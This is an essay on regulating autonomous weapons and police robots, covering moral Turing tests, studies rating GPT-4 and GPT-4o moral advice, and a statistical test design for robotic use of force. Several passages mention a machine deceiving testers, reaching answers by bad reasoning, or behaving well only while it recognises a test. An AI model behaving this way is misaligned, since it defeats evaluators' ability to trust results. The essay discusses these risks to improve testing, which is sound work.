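The laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them. Since 2014, states have discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. About 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United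 States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

Supporters could try to negotiate elsewhere. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, says that some observers and former military officers want states to be ready to do so. The 1997 Ottawa Treaty against anti-personnel mines is a precedent. Asaro acknowledges that the ban on landmines has not eliminated them, but argues it has made them harder to produce profitably and to use without repercussions.

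The Red Cross wants a binding treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and restrict the rest. Engineers might overcome the objection to unpredictability by building a better weapon, but the ban on targeting people would apply however good the weapon's record was. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants to prohibit weapons that target people, along with any that people cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires. It also worries about who would be accountable, a concern that better performance would not resolve.

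The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires both realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. A weapon could meet its requirements and still violate Asaro's rule, because a commander could exercise judgement when activating the weapon and not when it selects a target.

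Reliability was also at issue in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude AI models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current frontier models were not reliable enough and that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be trusted to show the judgement of professional troops. He also said that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, so his objection was largely about performance and might no longer apply if the technology and its safeguards improved.

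The Pentagon wanted permission to use the models for all lawful purposes. Its officials said they did not want weapons that operated without human involvement, but that a supplier should not set the limits. They were mainly arguing about who should decide what is reliable enough, not about whether Claude already was. In their view, the limits would come from the law and the department's own rules, including Directive 3000.09, which the department can rewrite.

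## Moral Turing tests and what they measure

Anyone deciding whether a machine is reliable enough to use force has to compare its conduct with people's. One proposal for making this comparison borrows from Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a computer without knowing which is which. The computer does well if the judge often fails to identify it.

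In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted Turing's imitation game into a moral Turing test. In its simplest form, the conversation is only about morality, and the machine passes if the judges cannot identify it more often than chance would allow. The test is attractive mainly because people can use it without first settling which ethical theory is correct, but it is limited because a machine could talk well about honesty and still cheat.

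*Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) describes a version of the moral Turing test based on actions. Judges would read pairs of descriptions of morally significant things that a person and a machine had actually done, after the testers had removed anything that revealed which was which. The machine would fail if the judges identified it more often than they would by chance.

### Why being recognisable should not count against a machine

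Suppose a hospital compares a robot porter with human porters by leaving 100 lost wallets for each to find. The robot hands in all 100 and the people hand in 80. A judge who knows that the robot never keeps a wallet can identify the human in the 20 pairs where a wallet goes missing. Guessing in the other 80 makes the judge right about 60% of the time overall, so the robot fails the test by being more honest than the people.

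Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a comparative version of the test to address this problem. Judges say whether one of the two acted less morally than the other, rather than which one is the machine. The machine passes if they do not rate it as the less moral one. In the hospital, they would presumably rate the human porter as less moral in 20 pairs and see no moral difference in the other 80, so the robot would pass.

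The comparative test turns the better-than-human goal into a test. It allows the machine to make mistakes, uses people as the standard, and does not require the machine to have a moral mind. But a tie counts as a pass, so the test matches the weakest wording in the 2008 report, which asked for robots that act "at least as ethically" as soldiers. In a test of the stronger goal, the machine would pass only if the judges found it better overall.

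The size of the test also affects the two versions differently. A judge who identifies the machine in 51 of 100 pairs could easily be guessing, but 51% of 10,000 pairs would be unlikely to be luck. A machine with one harmless mannerism could therefore pass a short identification test and fail a long one.

A short comparative test has the opposite fault. Suppose the judges must always pick one of the two as less moral, and they pick the machine in 55 of 100 pairs. That could be chance, so the machine would pass if the test fails only machines that are clearly worse. Anyone who uses the test to approve a machine should require its makers to show, with enough pairs, that it is not worse than people by more than some small margin, as drug companies do when they test a new drug against an existing one.

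### How high the comparison sets the bar

Allen, Varner and Zinser themselves worried, as Allen and colleagues report, that being indistinguishable from humans might be too low a standard for a machine. The comparative test has the same problem if it compares the machine with average people. A robot that needlessly damaged property as often as soldiers in Iraq did would tie with them and so pass.

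One remedy is to choose better humans, such as the soldiers Warner and colleagues surveyed after their ethics training. Another is to replace actual people with an imagined reasonable person, as Sean Welsh does in his tests for policing and self-defence.

Choosing better humans does not settle how to add up the results. Suppose a robot and a soldier each handle the same 100 encounters at a checkpoint. In 97, the robot is slightly more courteous than the soldier. In the other three, the robot shoots a civilian and the soldier does not. If the testers count who did better in each encounter, the robot wins 97 to 3, although nobody would want it at the checkpoint. The testers could instead ask the judges how serious each wrong was, or fail any machine that did worse than the person in even one encounter. The second rule comes close to demanding perfection, since even a very good machine will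 sometimes do worse than the person it is paired with. A separate limit on the gravest acts would be more reasonable, and would prevent courtesy from offsetting a killing.

The descriptions also cause problems because people judge an act partly by the intention behind it. A soldier who shoots a man reaching for his phone may have been frightened, vengeful or careless, and most judges would want to know which. A robot that fires at the same man may have misclassified the phone. Testers who include these explanations reveal which one is the machine, but if they leave them out, the judges may imagine a motive and condemn or excuse the act because of it. Counting breaches of a written rule reduces the problem, though some rules of war also depend on intention.

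### The two military versions

Lin and colleagues' "military Turing test" is much narrower. It appears in their discussion of proportionality, which they say would require a robot to calculate the minimum force necessary for military success. A robot would pass if tests showed it was at least as good as people at using no more force than needed.

That is only part of what proportionality requires. Suppose the smallest bomb that could destroy an enemy radio would also kill 30 people in the flat below. A robot that dropped it would use no more force than the task needed, but the harm could still be excessive for one radio, and the right decision might be to leave the radio alone. The test would therefore need some missions in which the lawful choice is to give up the objective.

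George Lucas, a philosopher who has taught at the US Naval Academy and the Naval Postgraduate School, uses the name "Arkin test" for a broader standard that covers distinction as well as proportionality. A robot passes if it complies with the laws of war and the rules of engagement at least as well as soldiers would in similar circumstances. In a talk summarised in Green's *Robot Morality*, Lucas answered "no" when asked whether a machine can have a conscience, but "maybe" when asked whether engineers could design a robot to comply with the laws of war and the demands of morality. His *Automated warfare* also offers guidance for robots in border surveillance and domestic law enforcement, where the law on force differs, so the test would need different rules.

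| Test | Who judges | What is compared | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Turing test, conversation | People who question both | Answers about morality | The judges cannot identify the machine more often than chance |
| Moral Turing test, actions | People who read anonymous descriptions | Pairs of actual actions | The same |
| Comparative moral Turing test | People who read anonymous descriptions | Pairs of actual actions | The judges do not rate the machine as less moral |
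| Military Turing test | Nobody specified, presumably military testers | How much force each uses | The robot is at least as good as people at using no more force than needed |
| Arkin test | Presumably military testers and lawyers | Compliance with the laws of war and the rules of engagement | The robot complies at least as well as soldiers in similar circumstances |

Neither military version involves deception, so the two share little with Turing's game except the comparison with people. They also rely on the law, whereas the comparative test relies on the judges' moral opinions. That makes the results easier to check, but it also means that a robot would not be penalized for a lawful but terrible attack.

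Lin and colleagues write that once an autonomous robot could tell combatants from civilians at least as well as a remote operator, the laws of war "would permit or even demand" its use. After a robot passed such a test, armies could drop the requirement that a human operator have eyes on the target. Asaro would reject that step whatever the result. Even someone who judges weapons only by their record should want the robot to do better than the operator before removing the operator, because a person who can stop an attack may catch some of the machine's errors.

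### The objection that these tests reward imitation

In 2016, Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued against using a moral Turing test at all. They thought that basing the test on imitation was a mistake, even in the version that compares actions, and that it left testers open to three kinds of failure. A machine could deceive them, reach an acceptable answer through bad reasoning, or behave worse than it was able to and still pass because people behave no better.

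They proposed verification instead, with engineers designing the machine's reasoning to be transparent and accountable so that they can reliably predict from it how the machine will perform. Arkin's governor, with its written constraints, shows what part of such a design might look like.

The usual reply is that a test can score outcomes without any imitation. If testers count how often a robot and a group of soldiers attack civilians in the same simulated village, the robot gains nothing by seeming human. Allen, Varner and Zinser had already dropped the need to pass for a person in their comparative version. Bohn defends the original idea in *The Moral Turing Test*, treating behaviour as good enough evidence that an AI acts morally. Diane Proudfoot replied to him in 2024, and he answered in 2025.

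A machine scored on outcomes does not need to pretend to be a person, but it could still deceive its testers. If it could recognise a test, it might behave well only while the test lasted. Testers would have to make the trials hard to tell from real work, or keep scoring outcomes after the machine was in use.

The worry about bad reasoning also remains. A robot might learn to hold its fire near white buildings because every hospital in its training was white. It would have a perfect record in a test village with a white hospital, but it might attack in a town with a brick one. An engineer who could inspect its reasoning would find the fault before anybody died, whereas a tester would find it only if they thought to test the robot near a hospital that wasn't white.

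As with Arkin's governor, verification can prove that a program follows its rules, but not that the rules or the labels are right. A large trained model has no list of clauses for engineers to read, so counting outcomes may be the best evidence available. Verifying a few critical limits would add to that evidence.

The third complaint is about where to set the pass mark. A robot that did only as well as soldiers could pass every test in the table and still fail Simpson and Müller's second condition, because its makers could have made it safer. Testers could fix this by comparing the robot with the best available machine as well as with people.

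### What happened when people rated language models

Chatbots made moral Turing tests easy to run. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared moral evaluations written by people with ones produced by GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The participants, 299 American adults, first rated the quality of the passages without knowing their source, and then tried to tell which came from a human and which from a computer.

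Hiding the source from raters mattered because people tend to distrust moral advice they know comes from a machine. They also expect machines to be more willing than people to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and may accept a decision from a robot that they would condemn in a person. If the raters had known the source, their ratings would have reflected these attitudes as well as the quality of the passages.

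The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher than the human ones on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. They also identified the source more often than chance. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the indistinguishability test. Allen, Varner and Zinser had proposed the comparative test because a machine could produce this combination of results.

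Eyal Aharoni gave a similar explanation, suggesting that people recognised the machine because its answers were "too good". The cues participants reported make this less certain. According to PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, about 70% mentioned word choice and the same share mentioned length. About 58% mentioned how emotional the explanation was, 48% how rational it was, 40% its clarity and 37% its grammar. Someone who has noticed that chatbots write long, tidy paragraphs can identify one without judging its moral reasoning.

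Style may also have raised the ratings, since a longer answer can look more thoughtful. Researchers could check this by having an editor match the human and machine passages in length and tone before anyone rated them. If GPT-4's advantage disappeared, the participants had been rating the writing. If it remained, the claim that they preferred its reasoning would be much stronger.

In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, against a harder human standard, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They took moral questions from The Ethicist, his advice column in the *New York Times*, and had Americans rate his advice and the model's. The participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

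"Correct" here means that the raters thought the advice was correct. They had no answer key, and many of them may have known less about ethics than Appiah does. In their ethical Turing test, the Andersons at least asked ethicists for their own answers. Appiah was also writing for newspaper readers, who may want to be surprised or entertained, and was not trying to get high ratings. The result shows that a model's advice can appeal to the public as much as a respected professional's, but not that the model is better at ethics than he is.

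GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, so their scores are weak evidence of how newer models would do. The method still has the same limits, because a more capable model could write more appealing answers without being any more likely to act on them.

### Why good advice is weak evidence of good conduct

Both experiments are comparative moral Turing tests based on words, so they have the same weakness that led Allen, Varner and Zinser to shift the test from conversation to action.

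The writer of a dilemma has also already noticed the moral problem, chosen the relevant facts and left out most of the others, so whoever answers it doesn't have to. Suppose an office asks an AI system to free storage space by deleting old files, and one folder contains the only copy of a patient's medical history. If asked whether it is wrong to destroy a patient's only records, the system would almost certainly say yes. But to protect the patient, it has to look inside the folder, recognise what it has found and stop, even though nobody has mentioned ethics and stopping means leaving the job unfinished.

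A model also gives up nothing by telling someone to return a lost wallet, but a model halfway through a task may have to abandon it to avoid doing wrong. Only a record of what AI agents do can show how they handle that conflict.

Training makes approval even less informative. Lin and colleagues discuss a method in which engineers would generate many robots, keep those with the best moral performance and breed the next generation from them. They point out that someone would first have to define the "most moral" robot without circular reasoning. As a practical substitute, AI companies have since trained language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. A model trained this way should be good at producing answers that people rate highly, so when new raters like its moral advice, they may only be confirming that the training worked.

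People can also be slow to approve of a machine that acts well. The London Underground first tested driverless trains in 1964, according to Allen and colleagues. Engineers insisted that these trains were safer than ones driven by people, but rail workers feared for their jobs and many passengers did not believe the engineers. In 2006, computers were driving Central Line trains through stations with a human driver still in the cab. Allen and colleagues expected a good safety record to overcome some of the resistance, though they thought most passengers would still prefer human judgement in a crisis. A panel of passengers might therefore have rejected a safe train, just as a panel of readers might approve an unsafe adviser. To find out whether either is safe, evaluators have to count what happens when it is used.

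### Testing competence as well as performance

In 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that researchers test language models for moral competence, not only moral performance. A model performs well if its answers are morally appropriate, and it is competent if it gives those answers because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A model that had merely memorised what people usually say about a familiar dilemma could perform well without being competent.

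A tester can look for the difference by changing a case slightly and checking that the answer changes only when it should. Suppose a patient refuses an operation after a clear explanation, and the model advises the doctor to respect her decision. If the tester adds that she is delirious, the advice should probably change. If the tester changes only her name or the colour of the walls, it should not. A model that failed either check would have given acceptable advice in the original case for the wrong reasons, or by luck. This method addresses a concern similar to Arnold and Scheutz's complaint about bad reasoning, but it requires no access to the machine's inner workings. It could also have exposed the robot that spared only white hospitals, if the tester had thought to vary the colour of the building.

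A competence test can show only that a model responds to the features that matter. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser meant more than that when they wrote about acting for the right reasons, so they could accept a perfect score without changing their view.

Competence does not guarantee good conduct either, since a soldier may understand the law perfectly and still shoot a prisoner. It is also not always necessary. A robot that guards one empty strip of land might build up an excellent record by following a few fixed rules, and an army that used it only there could rely on that record. The case for testing competence is stronger for an assistant that does many kinds of work, because it will meet situations that no tester has tried. Knowing which features of a case change its decisions gives people some basis for predicting what it will do in those situations.

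## A test for policing and self-defence

A robot that answers emergency calls or guards a shopping centre would work under stricter limits on force than a soldier does, so it would need its own test. The 2008 report by Lin and colleagues does not contain one. Besides the military Turing test, it describes a "legal Turing test" that Lawrence Solum imagined in 1992, but in that test a court decides whether an AI could stand trial in its own right, which concerns the machine's legal status rather than its conduct.

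Lin and colleagues' chapter on risk outlines a procedure in which engineers would first try the robot in artificial surroundings without people, then put it through increasingly difficult trials, and let it meet civilians only at the end. They would accept its use once its mistakes were, on average, no worse than a typical soldier's. They do not say what the trials should contain or how to score them. They expected military robots to lead to civil ones that control crowds and chase criminals, and they thought that a security robot that killed a small child would have greater repercussions than a military robot that killed a noncombatant far away.

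### The law that the test would apply

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable seizures governs most uses of force by police against suspects. Three Supreme Court decisions supply most of what a test would need.

In 1974 a Memphis officer shot Edward Garner, a 15-year-old who was climbing a fence to escape after a burglary. The officer was reasonably sure the boy was unarmed. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that police may not use deadly force against a fleeing suspect unless it is necessary to prevent escape and they have probable cause to believe he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury, and that they should give a warning if they can.

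*Graham v. Connor* (1989) covers force more generally. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, hurried out of a shop because the queue for orange juice was too long. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car he was in, and police injured him while he was having an insulin reaction. The Court's test is whether a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight and often with only a split second to decide, could have acted the same way. The answer depends on how serious the suspected crime is, whether the suspect poses an immediate threat, and whether he is resisting or fleeing, but not on the officer's motives.

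In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that courts judging a police shooting must consider all the circumstances, including what led up to it. An officer near Houston had stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When the car began to move, the officer jumped onto the doorsill and within about two seconds fired the first of two shots, killing Barnes. The lower courts had considered only the moment of danger, when the officer was clinging to a moving car. The Supreme Court rejected that approach but did not decide whether an officer's own part in creating the danger counts against him.

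The United Nations' Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms (1990) are stricter, though they are not a treaty. They allow police to fire at people only to counter a grave danger, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means would not be enough. Police may intentionally kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. American courts do not generally require officers to choose the least forceful option.

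Suppose a man with a knife walks towards an officer who could step back and lock a door between them. An American court might find it reasonable to shoot him. Under the UN principles, the officer should have locked the door if that would have been enough. A robot that fired could pass one standard and fail the other, so testers have to choose which standard to use. In a preliminary draft, *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?*, Asaro (2016) argues that American federal, state and local policies all fall short of international standards. He thinks a robot that perfectly followed most of these policies would be "dangerous and downright scary".

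### A defender with no life to lose

Private self-defence has three main requirements, though the details vary by place. Force must be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would stop the attack. The attack must be imminent, so a threat to come back next week is not enough. The force must also be proportionate, which normally rules out deadly force except against a threat of death or serious injury. Some American states also require people to retreat before using deadly force if they can do so safely.

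A robot cannot meet these requirements on its own behalf. If a man swings a hammer at it, its owner may lose property, and the law does not generally allow anyone to kill merely to protect property. The Iowa Supreme Court applied this rule to a simple machine in *Katko v. Briney* (1971). The owners of an empty farmhouse had rigged a shotgun to fire when somebody opened a bedroom door, and it badly wounded a man who had broken in to take old bottles and jars. The court upheld damages against the owners because they could not use a device to do what they could not lawfully have done in person.

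A robot's use of serious force can therefore be justified only as defence of other people. Self-defence, the most common reason an officer has for shooting, does not apply. After police in Dallas killed a man with a robot in 2016, the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, explained that the choice of weapon does not necessarily change the constitutional test. But using a robot changes the facts to which a court applies that test. A post on Duck of Minerva argues that an operator away from the scene is not under pressure to shoot before being shot, and that a robot able to deliver a lethal attack can usually deliver tear gas or a flashbang instead.

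If a man reaches into his jacket, for example, an officer who waits to see what he takes out may die, but a robot alone with him can wait. If he is standing beside a hostage, the robot has to consider the danger to her, and its justification for using force becomes much more like an officer's.

Lin and colleagues see a drawback to the restraint that Arkin wanted. A military robot might be worth $100,000 to millions of dollars, and they ask whether it should be able to protect itself if, say, an American civilian threatens to destroy it. An enemy might also capture and reprogram a robot that will not fight back. They conclude that designers may need to compromise between having a robot hold its fire and having it resist damage and capture.

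In policing, the law settles much of the question of whether a robot may defend itself. The robot is property, however expensive it is. Capture is more troubling because a thief could turn an armed robot on somebody, but an attack that might happen next month is not imminent. Engineers could deal with most of the danger by making the weapon lock and the software erase itself when someone seizes the robot. Fighting back could also make matters worse, since a bystander who reasonably believed the robot was about to hurt him might be entitled to defend himself.

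### Building the test

A test of police robots could keep the anonymity of the comparative moral Turing test but replace the judges' moral opinions with legal standards. It would have six steps:

1. Write scenarios in which the testers know the facts, such as whether an object is a gun or a phone. In some, nobody poses a threat. In others, somebody will die or suffer serious injury unless the police use force.
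2. Give the officers and the machine the same information, including raw video, sound and the dispatcher's message.
3. Put a third person at risk in every scenario where force might be lawful, so that officers and machine have the same legal claim.
4. Send an anonymous record of each decision to a panel of lawyers, who judge it against a standard chosen in advance.
5. Count wrongful force and wrongful restraint separately.
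6. Publish the pass rule before the trials begin, including what the results must show for people of different races.

The scenarios should include people a machine might misread. Lin and colleagues cite the roboticist Noel Sharkey's example of a child who points an ice cream cone at a patrol robot. Asaro lists deaf and blind people, people having a medical emergency, and people who use canes or wheelchairs. If a deaf man keeps walking after an order to stop, a machine that treats silence as refusal may classify him as defiant.

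An experiment by Paul Taylor (2020) shows why the second step matters. Officers in a simulator answered a trespassing call, and in some trials the man suddenly pulled out a phone. 62% of the officers shot him when the dispatcher had said that he seemed to be holding a gun, compared with 28% when the dispatcher had not said what he was holding and 6% when the dispatcher had said that he was talking on a phone. If the officers heard the false report about a gun and the machine did not, the machine could look much better without having better judgement.

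The third step also makes the fourth possible. If officers faced danger and the machine did not, the panel could use the record to tell them apart. Testers could instead have the officers operate the robot by remote control, which would also compare the machine with the people most likely to do its job. *Graham* also helps because it makes motives irrelevant, so testers can omit fear and anger from the record without omitting anything the panel needs.

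Another difficulty is that the law excuses reasonable mistakes. An officer who shoots a man because his phone looked like a gun may have acted lawfully, even though the man was harmless. It is unclear what would count as a reasonable mistake for a machine that sees in infrared but might take an umbrella for a rifle. The testers should therefore publish how many harmless people each side hurt, alongside the number of decisions the panel found unlawful.

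Wrongly failing to act raises the opposite difficulty, because it often breaks no law. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), a mother had repeatedly asked the police to enforce a restraining order against her estranged husband, who killed their three daughters. The Supreme Court held that she had no constitutional right to have the order enforced. A robot that watched a murder without intervening might get a perfect score on a test that counted only unlawful acts, as the 2008 goal does. The panel would need a second question, such as whether a competent officer would have stepped in.

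### A worked example

Suppose officers use force wrongly in 5% of the scenarios that do not justify it, and the makers of a machine claim that it does so in only 3%. Statisticians usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The number of trials needed on each side is roughly:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(0.05 × 0.95) + (0.03 × 0.97)] / (0.05 − 0.03)² ≈ 1,500
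```

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The terms in square brackets measure how much the two results vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference. Detecting a difference half as large would therefore require about four times as many trials, if the variation stayed the same.

These 1,500 trials must be independent and use only scenarios that do not justify force. If each officer handled 30 scenarios and the correlation between one officer's results were only 0.05, the officers' side would need 1 + (29 × 0.05) = 2.45 times as many trials, or about 3,700 trials with more than 120 officers. The machine would need to be tested on different scenarios, because repeated runs of a few would not be independent.

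The testers also need scenarios in which somebody needs protection. Suppose they use another 1,500 and set two conditions. The machine must show a statistically significant reduction in wrongful force, and the 95% confidence interval for wrongful restraint must rule out its being more than three percentage points worse than the officers. With invented results, and treating all the trials as independent, three machines might score as follows:

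| | Wrongful force | Wrongful restraint | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 75 of 1,500 (5%) | 150 of 1,500 (10%) | Comparison |
| Machine A | 45 of 1,500 (3%) | 150 of 1,500 (10%) | Meets both conditions |
| Machine B, which never uses force | 0 of 1,500 | 1,500 of 1,500 (100%) | Fails on restraint |
| Machine C | 45 of 1,500 (3%) | 210 of 1,500 (14%) | Fails on restraint |

Machine B never uses force wrongly, but it also protects nobody who needs force to protect them. It might still be a good choice for jobs where officers are close by or force is almost never needed. It fails the test only as a replacement for an officer in these scenarios.

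Machine A meets both conditions but could still fail on race. Suppose half of the 1,500 scenarios that do not justify force involve a Black person and half a white person, with everything else the same. The officers use force wrongly against 40 Black people and 35 white people, and the machine against 38 Black people and 7 white people. Almost all of the improvement goes to white people. Lenman's example of the unlucky million shows the same problem with averages. A pass rule could require a significant improvement for each group, but the testers would then need about 1,500 such scenarios per group on each side.

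The choice of margin for wrongful restraint is harder to defend. Suppose that only 50 of 10,000 alarming calls involve someone who needs the police to use force. At the rates in the table, officers would use force wrongly about 500 times and wrongly hold back 5 times. Machine C would use force wrongly about 300 times and wrongly hold back 7 times. It fails the test, even though it would prevent about 200 wrongful uses of force while leaving two more people unprotected. Many people would accept that exchange if the wrongful force were mostly deadly, but fewer would if it were mostly a hand on the arm. A city that would accept it should set a wider margin before it sees the results.

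The test needs a separate limit for rare and terrible errors, such as shooting a child. Even if a machine shot no children in 1,500 independent scenarios involving them, its true rate of shooting them could still be as high as one in 500 under the 3/n bound.

### How well officers do now

The 5% in the example is invented because nobody has a good figure for the real rate. Joshua Correll and his co-authors introduced the best-known laboratory task in 2002. Players see photographs of Black and white men holding either guns or harmless objects such as phones, and have less than a second to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". They gain 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one. They lose 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one. The penalty for wrongful restraint is therefore twice the penalty for wrongful force, which gives players a reason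 to shoot when in doubt.

In 2007 Correll and his co-authors compared more than 200 police officers with over 100 civilians. Both groups were quicker to shoot armed men who were Black and quicker to spare unarmed men who were white. The officers were faster and more accurate overall. Civilians needed less evidence of a gun to shoot a Black man than to shoot a white man, but the officers' final decisions showed no such difference.

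Lois James, Stephen James and Bryan Vila (2016) tested 80 officers in a more realistic simulator, with life-size video and a modified handgun. The officers took about a fifth of a second longer to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones. They were also less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones, even though they associated Black people with weapons in a separate test. This may be because they worried about the consequences of shooting a Black person. They also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than they would be on patrol.

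The two studies differ on whether race slows a decision to shoot or speeds it up, so the human baseline depends partly on the simulator. A machine's makers could choose the simulator that made officers look worst. Testers should run the officers and the machine on the same scenarios rather than use a human baseline from an earlier experiment.

Existing US records don't show how often police use force wrongly. The FBI began collecting national data on police use of force in 2019, but agencies take part voluntarily, and the data cover only deaths, serious injuries and shots fired at people. Newspapers have counted about 1,000 fatal police shootings a year. Neither source counts similar encounters that ended without force, which would be needed to calculate a rate. Both also leave out cases in which an officer held back and somebody suffered for it. Body-camera video could supply some of this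 missing information if independent reviewers took a random sample of all encounters, not just those that led to complaints.

### Reasonable people and the "deadly design problem"

Sean Welsh's *Ethics and Security Automata* (2018) proposes "reasonable person" tests, which don't need a human baseline. A machine passes if it acts as a reasonable person would in a set of situations. Welsh applies the idea to childcare, police and military robots, and he wants machines to grasp the spirit of the law as well as its letter. For instance, a robot ordered to keep everyone out of a building should probably let in a woman running from an attacker.

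This sets a higher standard than average police conduct, because an unreasonable act remains unreasonable however many officers commit it. But somebody has to decide what the reasonable person would do, and people who have had different experiences with the police may disagree about what looks threatening. Lin and colleagues considered a reasonable-person standard for judging what risks are acceptable and preferred one based on evidence and expert testimony. The two can be combined, with Welsh's approach supplying the right answers to the scenarios and trials showing how often the machine gives them.

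When courts judge whether an officer acted reasonably, they often give the officer the benefit of the doubt. *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* explains that this deference rests on the idea that police have a specialised skill, which automation would undermine. A panel that deferred to an unknown decision-maker might therefore give software the deference meant for experienced officers. It would be safer to defer to neither officers nor software.

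Asaro (2016) doubts that engineers should be trying to pass such tests. *Hands up, Don't Shoot!* describes a "deadly design problem": designers of police robots must either work out how a robot should deal with people when violent force is an option, or rule out that option. A robot might learn to recognise raised hands, but the law on force requires judging whether a person is able to hurt somebody and intends to, which is much harder.

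The machine may detect dark-skinned hands less reliably than light-skinned ones. In his draft on Robocop, Asaro mentions automatic taps that fail to detect dark skin. A robot with a similar fault would make more mistakes about Black people even if its rules never mentioned race. The breakdown by race in the worked example could reveal this if the actors varied in skin tone and the lighting was sometimes poor.

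Asaro also calls existing police performance a "terrifying low bar". That is a good objection to comparing the machine with average officers, and testers could instead apply the UN principles or recruit the best-trained officers. But even a low bar is useful for rejecting machines that fall below it. Asaro further questions whether machines should ever have this power. This doubt is close to the dignity argument, and no test score could resolve it.

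### What a simulator leaves out

The scenarios should begin with the emergency call, because a simulation that begins when the suspect reaches for his waistband leaves out much of good policing. Before then, an officer could have parked farther away, waited for a colleague, spoken more calmly or let the suspect go and visited him the next day. *Barnes* makes these earlier choices matter more legally, since courts can no longer look only at the final seconds. The scenarios should branch according to what the officer or machine does, and the test should give a machine credit for avoiding the confrontation.

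Evidence suggests that earlier choices make a large difference. Robin Engel and her co-authors (2022) found that when police in Louisville, Kentucky, were trained to calm encounters, uses of force fell by about 28% and injuries to members of the public by about 26%. The training mostly taught officers to slow encounters down, and the study did not measure whether they became better at telling phones from guns. Like the ethics lessons for soldiers in Iraq, this training raises the human standard that a machine has to beat.

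Hamilton and Shackelford (2025), in *Robocops to the Rescue?*, argue that one way to reduce police misconduct is to have fewer face-to-face encounters, and that reformers should consider using robots to do this. Barnes died after a stop over tolls, which a camera and a bill in the post could have dealt with. A robot that replaced such stops might save lives without using force or making any difficult judgement, but a shooting simulator would not measure that benefit.

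The test would also miss any increase in encounters between robots and the public. Asaro expects police to use data from past police work to decide where robots patrol. The robots would go mostly to poor and minority neighbourhoods, record more offences there because they patrolled there more, and so produce data that seemed to justify more patrols. The extra encounters could cancel out the benefit of a lower error rate, just as more frequent wars could.

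### Police robots and the rules for them

Police already use many robots, but few carry weapons, and none of the well-known cases tested a machine's own judgement about force. *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, describes designs ranging from remote-controlled machines to patrol robots that follow a route without supervision. In Chula Vista, California, police have sent drones to more than 16,000 calls since 2018, mainly to show officers what is happening before they arrive. In China, a spherical robot called the RT-G travels over land and water and helps police in dangerous situations, according to Robophilosophy's *A Truck Tire for the Police*, which draws on press reports from December 2024.

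The best-known case is from Dallas, where a gunman killed five police officers in July 2016 and then held out inside a college building. After negotiations broke down, police killed him with C-4 explosive attached to a bomb-disposal robot. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch told Truthdig, in *Killer Robots Pose Potential Problems for Future Policing*, that the device was really a remotely controlled drone, and that police called it a robot because their inventory listed it as one. People chose the target and when to set off the explosive, so the case doesn't show whether a machine could make such a decision well.

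It does raise the question of necessity. The ACLU accepted that killing by remote control might be appropriate in extraordinary situations where lethal force is justified. But a robot that could carry explosive to the gunman might also have carried gas, and a panel would have to ask whether gas would have protected everyone nearby. In the same year, according to Isaacs and colleagues, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker. *Policing Police Robots* (Joh, 2016) suggests that robots could make arrests and searches safer for suspects as well as officers.

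In the United States, states and cities set most of the rules. A 2021 California law requires police to get approval from local elected officials for military equipment, including some robots. In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use remote-controlled robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed its decision about a week later after a public backlash. Oakland police dropped a similar proposal. In North Dakota, a 2015 bill would originally have banned weapons on police drones, but Asaro notes that legislators amended it to allow "non-lethal" ones such as Tasers and tear gas.

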